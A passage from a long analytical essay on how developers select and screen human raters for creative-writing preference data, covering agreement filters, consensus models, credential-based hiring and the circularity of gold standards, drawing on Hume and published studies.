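and a B rater's is about 0.70. A developer who sets the cutoff at 0.72 and has enough verdicts from each person will remove every B rater. Reported agreement rises from about 0.73 to 0.82 and κ from 0.46 to 0.64, though nobody judges better than before.

The B raters fail because they are fewer. If B had made up 60% of the pool, the same cutoff would have removed every A rater. In an evenly divided pool, both schools would average 0.724 and everyone would stay. An agreement filter therefore favors the school with more applicants, whereas a gold test favors the school that wrote the answers. Members of the smaller school can still pass by making fewer mistakes. In this pool, an A rater can make mistakes on almost 14% of pairs and still reach 0.72, while a B rater can make mistakes on only 7%.

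Real filters use fewer verdicts, so chance matters too. If each rater judges 100 random pairs, about 84% of A raters and 29% of B raters reach the cutoff. School A then makes up about four-fifths of the pool, and the developer has also rejected about one in six careful A raters, who missed the cutoff by chance.

Dropping items creates a different problem, because it removes most of the evidence that there are two schools. Suppose three random members of the original pool judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. That retains 73% of the pairs on which the schools agree but only 27% of the disputed ones, so disputed pairs fall from 30% of the data to 14%. In this model, each school has a firm preference in the disputed pairs, so these are not near ties, although a developer could argue that the discarded pairs had no joint verdict to learn.

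### What filtering has achieved

The best early record of agreement in preference data is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, which preceded InstructGPT. Summaries are an easier case than fiction because a summary can simply be false. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed together. With chance agreement at 50%, these rates correspond to κ values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

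Discussion may have changed the researchers' verdicts in either of two ways. One researcher may have pointed out that a summary contained an invented detail, and the other may have looked again and seen it. Hume would approve, since he expected argument to correct judgments of this kind. Or one researcher may have given way to the other. The paper doesn't distinguish between these cases. In both, the verdicts were no longer independent, so agreement after discussion was weaker evidence than agreement between two people who hadn't talked.

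The team also tried filtering its hired labelers. Leaving out those with poorer agreement "did not help", and filtering in general made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to omit. The paper gives no figures for these trials. The researchers had already screened labelers for speed and agreement and fired the worst performers, so the trials are weak evidence about an unscreened pool. They do suggest that once careless labelers are removed, the loss of data from further filtering may outweigh any gain in label quality.

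Voting worked better. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That figure fits a pool with one school about as well as a pool with two, so it doesn't show that voting cancelled out random mistakes and uncovered a common standard. If everyone shared one standard and made independent mistakes, the majority of three should agree with a fourth person about 78% of the time. In the 60/40 pool of two schools, where single raters agree 73% of the time, the majority of three should agree with a fourth person 77% of the time.

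Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether raters who agree are also right. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to evaluate summaries. In the first round, workers had to pass an attention check and match the researchers' ratings with at most one mistake. Of the 26 who did, 12 completed ten longer tasks, and eight of those finished the final task. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534. Among 276 workers who had skipped the screening, it was 0.080, barely better than chance.

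So the screening clearly removed a great deal of noise. The researchers also used low agreement sensibly in one case. When a worker who had passed the first round agreed poorly with the others on the longer tasks, they checked the timing records and found that the worker had submitted most answers in less time than a person needs to read the article. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Low agreement was only the reason to check, and the evidence of carelessness came from the timing, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the summaries.

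It is much less clear whether the consistent workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and expert judgment was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that the interval is too wide to support a conclusion, though it does make a very strong correlation unlikely. The sample was large enough to reveal one, since GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83. The consistent workers' scores did correlate significantly with those of a second group, recruited through a company that vets online workers, but neither group has been shown to agree with experts.

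The researchers also filtered the 276 unscreened workers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of answers. As they raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, alpha rose from 0.380 to 0.754, higher than in any other group doing the task. But the share of workers retained fell from 19.2% to 7.6%, and only 18 of the 30 tasks still had any answers, with an average of 1.2 workers per task. Choosing a cutoff by alpha alone would therefore favor the strictest one, which leaves the least evidence.

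### Agreement in recent writing data

*Beyond Correctness* used agreement to select items for its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The annotators had completed eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples with agreed answers and group discussion of disagreements. Amabile would have avoided such training because it creates some of the agreement the researcher later wants to measure. The paper mentions measuring agreement at the end of the training but gives no coefficient.

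The missing agreement coefficient matters for interpreting the results. Ordinary reward models, which output a score directly, matched the benchmark's preferences only 52.7% of the time on average. The models may be insensitive to style, or the labels may mix several tastes. Suppose raters from the 60/40 pool chose between the texts in each pair, and the majority of three raters set each label. A flawless reader from school A would match 87% of the labels and a flawless reader from school B 79%. If every pair were disputed, those figures would fall to 62% and 38%. A model with definite preferences could then score near 50%, and an agreement coefficient would help to show how contested the pairs were.

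The labels follow some pattern that a model can learn. The best reward model, which generates written reasoning before choosing a text, matched the labels on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese. The three models of this type averaged about 65% over both languages, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a good score. But the pattern may not be literary quality. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the paper describes the texts as matched for length. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average less reliable.

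*RAVEL* used two annotators per text and reports a κ of 0.71, which is high for judgments of writing. The guidelines for one of its tasks, filling in a missing passage, help to explain the agreement. They gave a sample passage 4 points out of 5 and required a score below 3 for factual errors, pointless repetition or mixed languages, all faults that two people with different tastes can agree on.

The final recheck by the five annotators who agreed most with the others is a reasonable way to catch slips, but its effect on taste depends on who is in the pool. If the 36 annotators had been split 60/40 between two schools of taste, and each had 100 verdicts to compare with one other person's, about four of the top five would have come from the majority. Their corrections would have moved the remaining disputed items toward that school.

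### Grading raters without an answer key

All these filters give agreement with any rater the same weight. A more discriminating method estimates the right answers and the raters' skill together. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes a model in which each item has one hidden true answer, and each rater has an error table that gives her chance of reporting each answer when a particular one is true. The key assumption is that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds the assumption that a rater's errors depend only on the true answer, not on the particular item.

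A common way to fit the model starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as true. The program counts how often each rater departs from those verdicts to fill in her error table. It then estimates the true verdicts again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

A small example shows how skill can emerge from agreement alone. Three raters, X, Y and Z, choose between many pairs of poems. X agrees with Y on 58% of pairs and with Z on 58%, while Y and Z agree on 52%. Under the model, two raters with reliabilities p and q satisfy

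2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.16 for X with Y, 0.16 for X with Z, and 0.04 for Y with Z. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the last gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for X, so her reliability is 0.9. The same steps give 0.6 for both Y and Z. If Y and Z now prefer one poem and X prefers the other, X's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for her choice, and the other two votes together give 2.25 to 1 for theirs. The combined odds favor X's choice by 4 to 1, so under this model an expert can outweigh two poor judges, which cannot happen under a majority vote.

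The same agreement rates would also arise from reliabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would make all three raters wrong more often than right. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a related limit for AI judges whose scores nobody can check against gold labels. With two possible scores, the true ranking of the models under evaluation is recoverable if a judge is consistent and doesn't tend to reverse good and bad. With three or more, it is not recoverable in general, even from unlimited data. The proof uses only how often each judge gives each score, so it doesn't apply directly to methods that compare raters item by item. Even so, results from four- and five-point scales for writing may depend heavily on assumptions that the scores can't confirm.

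The independence assumption fails in a pool with two schools, because members of school B disagree with school A on the same pairs and for the same reason. If the program starts from the majority verdict in the large 60/40 pool, it treats A's answer as correct on nearly every disputed pair. It then estimates a reliability of 0.9 for A raters and 0.66 for B raters, the same scores they would get on a gold test that school A had written.

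### When the pool has more than one standard

Anthropologists faced a similar difficulty when, as outsiders, they asked people about a community's beliefs. Romney and colleagues introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986 to address it. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the method to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. Like Dawid and Skene's model, the theory's basic form assumes one key and independent errors, but it includes a check for whether there is only one key.

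The researcher first makes a table of the chance-corrected agreement between each pair of people. If there is one key, each entry should be the product of the two people's competences, as in the equation for X, Y and Z, so a single list of competences explains the whole table. An eigendecomposition finds that list by splitting the table into separate patterns and measuring the size of each, called its eigenvalue. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) estimates each person's competence from the largest pattern, then averages everyone's answers, weighted by competence. By a common rule of thumb, the people share one key if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the next.

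The following table shows the results of the check for large pools with different shares of the two schools. All raters are equally careful, and the schools still disagree on 30% of pairs.

| School A's share of the pool | Average agreement | κ | First eigenvalue ÷ second | B raters' estimated competence relative to A raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2.6 | 75% |
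| 80% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 5.3 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.64 | No second pattern | No B raters |

Average agreement and κ hardly change between the first two rows and show no division. The eigenvalue ratio falls below 3 in both rows, which does indicate one. In the 60/40 pool, the second pattern also gives every A rater a positive number and every B rater a negative one, so the developer can sort the raters into their schools without knowing beforehand that the schools existed.

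The 80/20 pool passes the check comfortably, so a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the raters share one standard and that a fifth of them are bad at applying it. With these figures, the check misses a minority school that makes up less than about a third of the pool. It can also miss schools of equal size if they rarely disagree. For equal schools, the ratio is (1 − d)/d, where d is the share of disputed pairs, so it reaches 3 when d is a quarter. The developer should therefore look at the second pattern whatever the ratio is, before removing anyone, because the pool looks like the last row once an agreement filter has removed school B.

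A low ratio doesn't prove that there are two schools either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.7 and 8.92 for two sets of judgments about art, which might suggest a divided group and a united one. But it also reports ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for two sets of answers about the capitals of American states, which aren't a matter of taste. Those low ratios may reflect misconceptions that many people shared, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, since a shared mistake can look just like a shared standard.

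A very high ratio may also mean only that the raters are copies of each other. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had one language model answer moral dilemmas as four invented people from each of 20 countries. All 20 panels passed the check, and the median ratio was 23.3 with one of the models tested. Because the four personas could all end up giving the same answers, the paper separately counts the dilemmas on which they split, about 9% for that model. Human raters who learned from the same 50 examples are much less alike than those personas, but their agreement also comes partly from a common source.

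Later versions of cultural consensus theory allow for several answer keys at once, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a model of this kind. Given enough verdicts from the 60/40 pool, such a model should recover a key for each school and rate careful members of both as equally competent by their own school's key. It would not show the developer which key belongs to the true judges, because if the two schools exchanged all their verdicts, only the names in the agreement table would change.

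## Credentials as evidence of taste

Developers can use agreement tables to sort raters into schools of taste, but not to decide which school to hire. Some developers decide by looking at what candidates have published, won or sold. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, set out such a rule in unusual detail in *Writing Specialist*, an advertisement from early 2026. It offered $40 to $125 an hour to people who would "evaluate, refine, and create elite-level writing". Fiction writers had to meet at least two of five conditions, and poets had to meet all four of theirs. Applicants had to give public proof of every claim, such as a web address or an ISBN.

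### Whose approval each condition reports

| Condition | Whose verdict it passes on | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction: novel deal with a major publisher | Editors, who also consider what will sell | Some practice in writing |
| Fiction: novel sales above 50,000 | Buyers, most of whom decide before reading the book | Little |
| Fiction: ten or more stories in major outlets | Magazine editors | Repeated practice in writing |
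| Fiction: award recognition, such as a Hugo or Nebula finalist place | Voting fans for the Hugo, fellow writers for the Nebula, juries for many other prizes | Little |
| Fiction: critical acclaim, such as a starred review | Reviewers | Little |
| Poetry: advanced degree in writing or literature | Teachers | Practice and comparison |
| Poetry: publications in a wide range of traditional forms | Editors | Practice in those forms |
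| Poetry: history of awards, fellowships or residencies | Juries | Little |
| Poetry: a major-press collection, a leading magazine, or a major award or fellowship | Editors or juries | Little |

A degree is the best evidence among these credentials that a rater has had the practice and made the comparisons Hume requires of a true judge. Writing students usually have assigned reading, and many spend hours criticizing each other's drafts. A prize is weaker evidence because it mainly shows that other people approved of the writer's work, and writers who never won one may have practiced just as long.

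The fiction conditions also overlap. One novel from a major publisher with a starred review meets two of them, although the reviewer saw only a book that an editor had already chosen and probably improved. Ten stories accepted by several magazines meet only one, even though they reflect more separate decisions.

Another version of xAI's *Writing Specialist* had separate rules for screenwriters, who needed to meet only one condition. Ten million views on services like YouTube were enough, so screenwriters, unlike poets, could qualify through their audience without any editor or jury.

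xAI also told poets not to apply if their publication record was "primarily free verse", because the job required a deep understanding of classical forms. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* joked that this ruled out Walt Whitman. There is a sensible idea behind the rule, since a rater who can't hear a missing foot can't mark a sonnet properly. But a publication record shows what a poet chose to submit and what editors accepted. A free-verse poet may have written sonnets for years before giving them up. xAI could have tested the knowledge directly by asking applicants to find the metrical faults in a few stanzas, without turning away a whole style.

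The company has since relaxed these rules. SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor, Writing*, a later advertisement for similar work on Grok, requires five years of relevant professional writing or an equivalent record that outsiders can verify. Book deals, sales and awards are now preferred but not required. The company has also dropped the free-verse exclusion, though poets who show "formal range" still have an advantage. The top rate has fallen to $75 an hour. Applicants also submit two writing samples, so the company can assess their work directly instead of relying on other people's approval. Neither advertisement mentions having applicants judge anything, though the company may ask them to later in the hiring process.

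Less is public about the firms that recruit raters for other developers. Mercor, one of the best known, says its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Its chief executive said AI laboratories particularly want people with deep expertise. The screenwriter Robin Palmer spends 30 hours a week on creative writing through Mercor, looking at structure, characterization and clunky transitions. She compares the work to teaching a student. Handshake also connects experts with laboratories. The CBS News report doesn't give either firm's admission rules for creative writers.

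Job postings in this market usually leave out the developer's name, and the people hired must sign non-disclosure agreements. xAI automatically rejected applicants who relied on work covered by such agreements, so someone who had spent a year rating fiction for another laboratory could not have cited that experience, although few kinds are closer to the job.

### Good writers as judges

xAI relied on the judgment of editors, critics and prize jurors to identify good fiction writers, then hired those writers as judges. Under its rules, a magazine editor who had chosen stories for thirty years but published none of her own would not have qualified, and neither would a critic or a prize juror.

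*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* uses the same 28 people as writers and expert readers, on the grounds that "a good writer is also likely to be a good reader". This is plausible, since writers constantly choose between versions of their own sentences. Hume thought that practice gives skill in judging just as it gives skill in making, but a person can have much more practice at one than the other.

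Credentials can be much weaker evidence of judging skill than of writing skill. Suppose that approval by editors and juries correlates with writing skill at 0.6, and writing skill correlates with judging skill at 0.5. If nothing else connects approval with judging skill, their correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A writer two standard deviations above average in approval would then be, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above average as a judge. The first two correlations are invented, but any realistic figures would also weaken the connection.

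The direct evidence is limited and mixed. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews a study by Hickey of children's musical compositions. The three composers on the panel, who made music for a living, disagreed with each other so much that Hickey could not use their ratings. Three groups of music teachers, who regularly assessed students' music, agreed with each other and with music theorists. Three composers are too few to support a general conclusion, and they may have had good reasons to disagree.

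Kaufman and Baer also cite two studies of whether creative people judge differently. In one, highly creative judges were more restrictive in their ratings. In the other, more original judges gave higher ratings to more original work. The review calls these results opposite, but the same judge could be strict about most work and generous to the few pieces that are original. Neither result shows that creative people judge better.

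There is also an old argument that judging is easier than creating. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, quote the psychologist David Perkins's view that "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities". If he is right, many people who can't write a good story can recognize one, and a rule that admits only successful writers would exclude them.

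### Poets, fiction writers and students

Psychologists have compared expert and lay judges mainly to find out whether students could replace experts in the consensual assessment technique. For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues collected 205 short poems by college students, who had ten minutes to write something like a haiku on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

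Kaufman, Baer and Cole did the same in 2009 for 203 very short stories, with ten published writers as the experts. This time the correlation was 0.71.

To interpret these figures, one needs to know how consistent each group was. Both papers report coefficient alpha, which measures how reliable a panel's average rating is and differs from the Krippendorff's alpha used for agreement. It rises with the size of the panel:

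reliability of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two individual raters. For the poems, reliability was 0.83 for the ten poets and 0.94 for the students, but there were more students, which raises reliability. Solving the formula for ρ gives the estimates for individual raters in this table.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts (estimated) | 0.33 | 0.55 |
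| Two students (estimated) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Students' average and experts' average (reported) | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| One expert and the average of nine others (estimated) | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Individual students agreed very little with each other, but their average was steady because quirks cancel out across 106 people. Random error therefore can't explain the low correlation for poems. The students as a group preferred different poems than the poets did.

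For the stories, by contrast, the crowd of students matched the expert panel about as well as a single expert would have matched nine colleagues. A developer who only wanted to predict the experts' verdict on these stories could have hired a hundred students instead. Kaufman and colleagues are more cautious, because the correlation was 0.71 and they would want 0.90 before replacing experts.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students did better at judging stories than poems because more people read fiction than poetry, which fits Hume's emphasis on practice. But the experts differed too. All ten fiction writers had experience of reading students' work. The poets had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, and according to the 2008 poetry study, they generally read much better poems than the ones they judged. Kaufman and colleagues say in that study that teachers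 who know beginners' poems might be better judges of them than award-winning poets.

The poetry data also have problems. The instructions asked for roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would give an average of about 3.5. The poets' ratings averaged 3.09 and the students' 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the gap to the poets' higher standards, but the students may have paid less attention to the instructions. The paper also lists 6.88 as the highest average student rating on a scale that ended at 6, so at least one figure must be wrong.

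### Trained readers and AI prose

An early study of AI fiction also chose its judges by credential. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) devised 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story with help from eight people who had writing degrees, published books or university teaching posts. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Professional writers wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all since superseded, wrote the other 36. The experts' agreement averaged a κ of 0.41 across the 14 tests, and their counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69.

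The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with between 9% and 30% for the models' stories. This difference could account for most of the agreement. Suppose the experts could tell only whether a professional or a model had written a story, and at random passed professional stories on 85% of tests and model stories on 20%. Their κ would still be about 0.34. The study is good evidence that experts could tell professional fiction from the AI fiction of 2023, but weaker evidence that they would agree about two good stories.

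*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs with AI models. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three MFA-trained readers and about twenty general readers judged each pair of human and AI passages without knowing who had written which. On some trials they chose the better-written passage, and on others the one closer to the author's style.

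| | MFA-trained, before fine-tuning | MFA-trained, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI for writing quality | 27% | 58% | 57% | 70% |
| Chose AI for style | 29% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| κ within group, quality | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| κ within group, style | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The paper reports the preferences as odds ratios, which make them look larger than they are. For quality, the ratio rises from 0.13 to 1.87 among MFA-trained readers and from 1.82 to 5.42 among general readers. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. The paper describes the MFA-trained readers' first-round preferences as six- to eightfold, but a ratio of 0.13 means that they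 chose the human passage about 73% of the time, or a little less than three to one. The table's first-round percentages come from this conversion, and its second-round percentages come directly from the paper.

As panels, the MFA-trained readers and the general readers were almost equally reliable, even though individual general readers agreed very little with each other. The formula for reliability applies approximately to κ, and for writing quality in the first round it gives about 0.68 for three MFA-trained readers and 0.62 for nineteen general readers. The general readers' low agreement therefore doesn't show that their choices were noise, and the two groups preferred different writing.

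In the second round, the MFA-trained readers chose the AI's passages more often than not, which suggests that they weren't merely favoring the habits of their own programs. If they had been, they should have kept preferring passages by fellow students. A shared fashion could still explain their choices, because the models were fine-tuned on work by prize-winning literary authors, whom writing programs are likely to admire.

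The paper justifies using people with MFAs as experts by noting that 17 of the 20 young writers on a 2010 *New Yorker* list had the degree. This may be because good writers tend to take MFAs, or because the magazine's editors shared the programs' taste. Either way, the list shows only that the editors approved of these writers, and the editors' own standing as judges would still need to be established.

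### Better perception or a professional fashion

These studies find that experts differ from lay readers and agree more among themselves, but that does not show that experts judge better. Training may teach people to notice things that others miss, or it may teach them to admire whatever their profession currently admires. In either case, trained readers would differ from untrained ones and agree more with each other, and people with a little training would fall somewhere in between. Both explanations therefore predict the result of a study of paintings that Kaufman and Baer describe, in which experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract art and partly trained viewers fell in the middle.

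The closer agreement on stories also fits both explanations. Students may have learned to see more in fiction by reading it, or they may have learned the same conventions as the fiction writers.

A third possibility is that people with certain tastes are more likely to become experts. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gifted high school students who were keen on writing, but had no professional credentials, agreed well with each other and significantly with experts. The students had either picked up the experts' standards early or been inclined toward them from the start.

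Kaufman and Baer avoid the problem by holding that experts in a field "define, through their collective wisdom, what is creative". On this view, the students could not have been right about a poem if the poets disagreed with them. This convention is workable for research, and a developer may also adopt it. But it makes a credential part of the definition of good judgment, so the credential no longer counts as evidence of good judgment. The 2008 paper is more careful and says that experts who agree may still share inappropriate standards or "have a biased agenda".

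Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, treating the venue where a poem appeared as the ground truth about its quality. On 90 poems, the language model Claude 3 Opus matched this ranking with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the best result from non-experts. The model may have learned to recognize quality, or the sort of poem that certain editors publish. It may also have seen some of the published poems in training.

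People may also be able to learn to match experts quickly. The 2009 paper describes an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran in which five people with backgrounds in psychology saw example drawings that experts had rated. They then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. If a short session can produce such close agreement, agreeing with experts may not require years of trained perception. But the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so these people might have agreed with the artists even without seeing the examples.

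A few findings favor perception as the explanation. Kaufman and Baer report that professional flower designers distinguished between designs much more than undergraduates did. The 2008 paper also cites several studies in which expert judges of art agreed even across cultures. A local fashion wouldn't produce such agreement, although artists in different countries may have learned from the same books and teachers.

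Clichés allow a more direct test of the two explanations. In *Readers Prefer*, the more confidently a program identified a first-round passage as AI-written, the less likely MFA-trained readers were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such aversion. They may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not minded.

To find out, a researcher could ask both groups to mark the phrases in each passage that they think are common in published fiction, then check their answers against a large collection of books. She could then show the general readers the actual counts, without saying that common phrases are bad, and ask them to choose again. If they had missed the clichés at first and now chose the AI passage much less than 57% of the time, closer to the trained readers' 27%, the original difference was largely due to perception.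 If they had spotted the clichés from the start and kept their preferences, the two groups have different standards.

Pointing out a feature can suggest that it is a fault. A control group should therefore see equally accurate counts of something trained readers don't care about, such as three-syllable words. If the control group's choices change just as much, the readers were probably responding to the suggestion.

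A longer study could separate the effects of training from those of selection by tracking people who apply to writing programs. It would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, testing both groups before the course and two years later. The program could not be credited with the change if both groups' preferences had moved equally far toward the teachers'. If only the admitted students' preferences had moved, the marking test would show whether they had also learned to notice more.

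## Whether the selection is circular

A developer may trust a novelist's taste because good editors published her, and judge the editors good because they publish novelists like her. Hume's critics have accused him of the same kind of circle since the 1930s. The standard statement of the charge comes from Peter Kivy, an American philosopher of art, whose 1967 essay *Breaking the Circle* appears in Babich (2019), *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Kivy sets out the circle in three steps:

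1. Good works of art are the works that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are people who have the five qualities of a true judge.
3. People who have the five qualities are the people who approve good works.

Someone who doesn't yet know which works are good can't use step 3 to find a critic, and without a critic she can't use step 1 to find a good work.

Kivy thought the charge was only partly fair. He argued that step 3 holds for practice and comparison. Hume describes practice as frequent study of a "species of beauty", so an observer would have to recognize beauty before she could tell whether a critic had practiced. But she could recognize good sense and freedom from prejudice in how a person reasons about any subject. Kivy thought delicacy could also be seen outside art, because Hume links it to delicacy of passion, a tendency to feel the events of one's own life keenly. A developer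 who followed this suggestion would screen raters for delicacy by how strongly they react to events in their own lives.

Windsor agrees about good sense and prejudice but not about the other qualities. Hume recommends a delicate taste as a remedy for people who feel life's troubles too keenly, which suggests that they don't usually have one. Practice must include bad works as well as good ones, because a critic who knew only good works couldn't tell how bad a work is, so an observer can check how much she has read without ranking any of it. On Windsor's account, the serious threat of circularity is to delicacy, the one quality that belongs to taste itself.

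This is awkward for developers because delicacy is the quality for which they most need a gold test, and a gold test relies on somebody's verdicts about the works. They can check other qualities without such verdicts by counting the stories a candidate has read, setting her a reasoning problem, and seeing whether her ratings change when an author's name appears.

### The same argument about raters

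An objector could make a parallel argument about screening:

1. Good outputs are the ones that qualified raters prefer.
2. Raters qualify by matching gold judgments.
3. Gold judgments are what earlier qualified raters preferred.

Together, these premises imply that good outputs are the ones preferred by people who agree with earlier people of the same kind. This standard doesn't depend on what the outputs are like. In the two-school model, both schools could meet it, each with its own raters and gold judgments. But each premise is only partly true of real projects.

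Premise 1 can be read as a definition or as a claim about evidence. *Rewarding Creativity* treats it as a definition when it counts a match with its screenwriters as accuracy. Yet the team built its pairs of stories to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, so it had some idea of quality before any screenwriter made a choice. It also asked the screenwriters for written reasons. If one of them objects that a character acts on news she hasn't heard yet, anyone can read the story and check. On the second reading, a screenwriter's choice is evidence of quality that can be wrong, and the premise means only that qualified raters tend to prefer good outputs. That claim isn't circular, but premises 2 and 3 don't support it.

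Premise 2 describes a pure gold test, but many projects use a looser check. For *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on reward models for fiction, students of English scored several continuations of the same story premise. After every 50 groups of stories, the team reviewed a random sample for "consistency and correctness". A reviewer can check consistency without judging the stories, for instance by looking for scores that contradict each other. But to check correctness, he must already have decided how good the stories are, and his opinion then serves as a gold judgment.

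Even a strict screen may make little difference to the final result. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors graded documents in subjects they had degrees in. A separate quality-control team could exclude people for reasons such as failed attention checks or low agreement with others, but not for reasons involving either of the two metrics under study. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews to the other 933 changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

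So few reviews could hardly have changed it much, but a developer could run the same check on a gold test of taste. The developer would have to let some rejected candidates judge stories anyway, then train one reward model with their judgments and one without. If the two models ranked new stories similarly, the screen would have had little effect on the result, even if the reasoning behind it was circular.

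Premise 3 is the least often true. It is partly true of *RAVEL*, which averaged two annotators' scores for each text to preserve the diversity of their judgments, but left the final check to the annotators who agreed most with the others. It would be fully true of another team that screened its raters against the released scores.

Earlier raters can also influence the gold through an AI model. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators wrote assessments of paired essays, reviews and stories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then merged similar points, removed vague ones and resolved conflicts. The result became the reference for scoring other models' critiques. Google presumably trained Gemini on human preferences, so the taste of raters outside the project may have influenced how it resolved the annotators' conflicts.

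Much of the gold described earlier comes from people who never had to match anyone else's judgments. For *Beyond Correctness*, two experienced writing instructors drafted blueprints for its 51 categories of writing. Annotators' votes then decided which text in each pair counted as better. The annotators had qualified under the project's rubric, but nobody had to pass a test to write it.

### Four faults with one name

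People use "circular" for several different faults. One is an empty definition, in which good works are whatever good judges approve and good judges are whoever approves good works. This definition excludes nobody, since even a panel that chose the worse story every time would satisfy it if its members agreed.

Question-begging evidence is different. The conclusion has content and may even be true, but the evidence supports it only for someone who already accepts it. *DocReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge the layout and style of documents, contains an example. Three annotators followed guidelines that, according to the paper, state general principles objectively. One principle is that people in different cultures commonly regard extremely narrow margins as unprofessional. The annotators agreed closely, and the paper infers that the rules do not depend on anyone's training or culture.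 But even if the three came from very different backgrounds, they all had the same guidelines. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rule about margins. To find out whether people in other cultures share that view of margins, the researchers would have to ask people who hadn't read the guidelines.

In a regress of judges, each panel qualifies by agreeing with the one before it. This isn't circular, because no panel vouches for itself, but the latest panel has no better claim to good taste than the first. No company has had infinitely many panels, so any real chain of panels must either loop back on itself or start with a panel that nobody tested.

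Someone chose that first panel, or its labels, as the standard without arguing for the choice. The choice may be excellent, but later raters' agreement with it is not a reason to think so.

The kind of gold a developer uses affects which fault arises:

| Source of the gold | Fault it tends to produce | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own labels | Unargued choice; question-begging evidence if the developer cites raters' high scores to show that the labels are good | The developer's preferences |
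| Senior experts | Regress of judges, since somebody had to recognize the experts | The decision about whose recognition counts |
| Majority vote | Question-begging evidence if the vote also decides which voters are competent; empty definition if "good" just means what the pool prefers | The decision about whom to invite |
| Raters' comments edited by an AI model | Regress of judges, through the people who trained the model | The decision to use that model |

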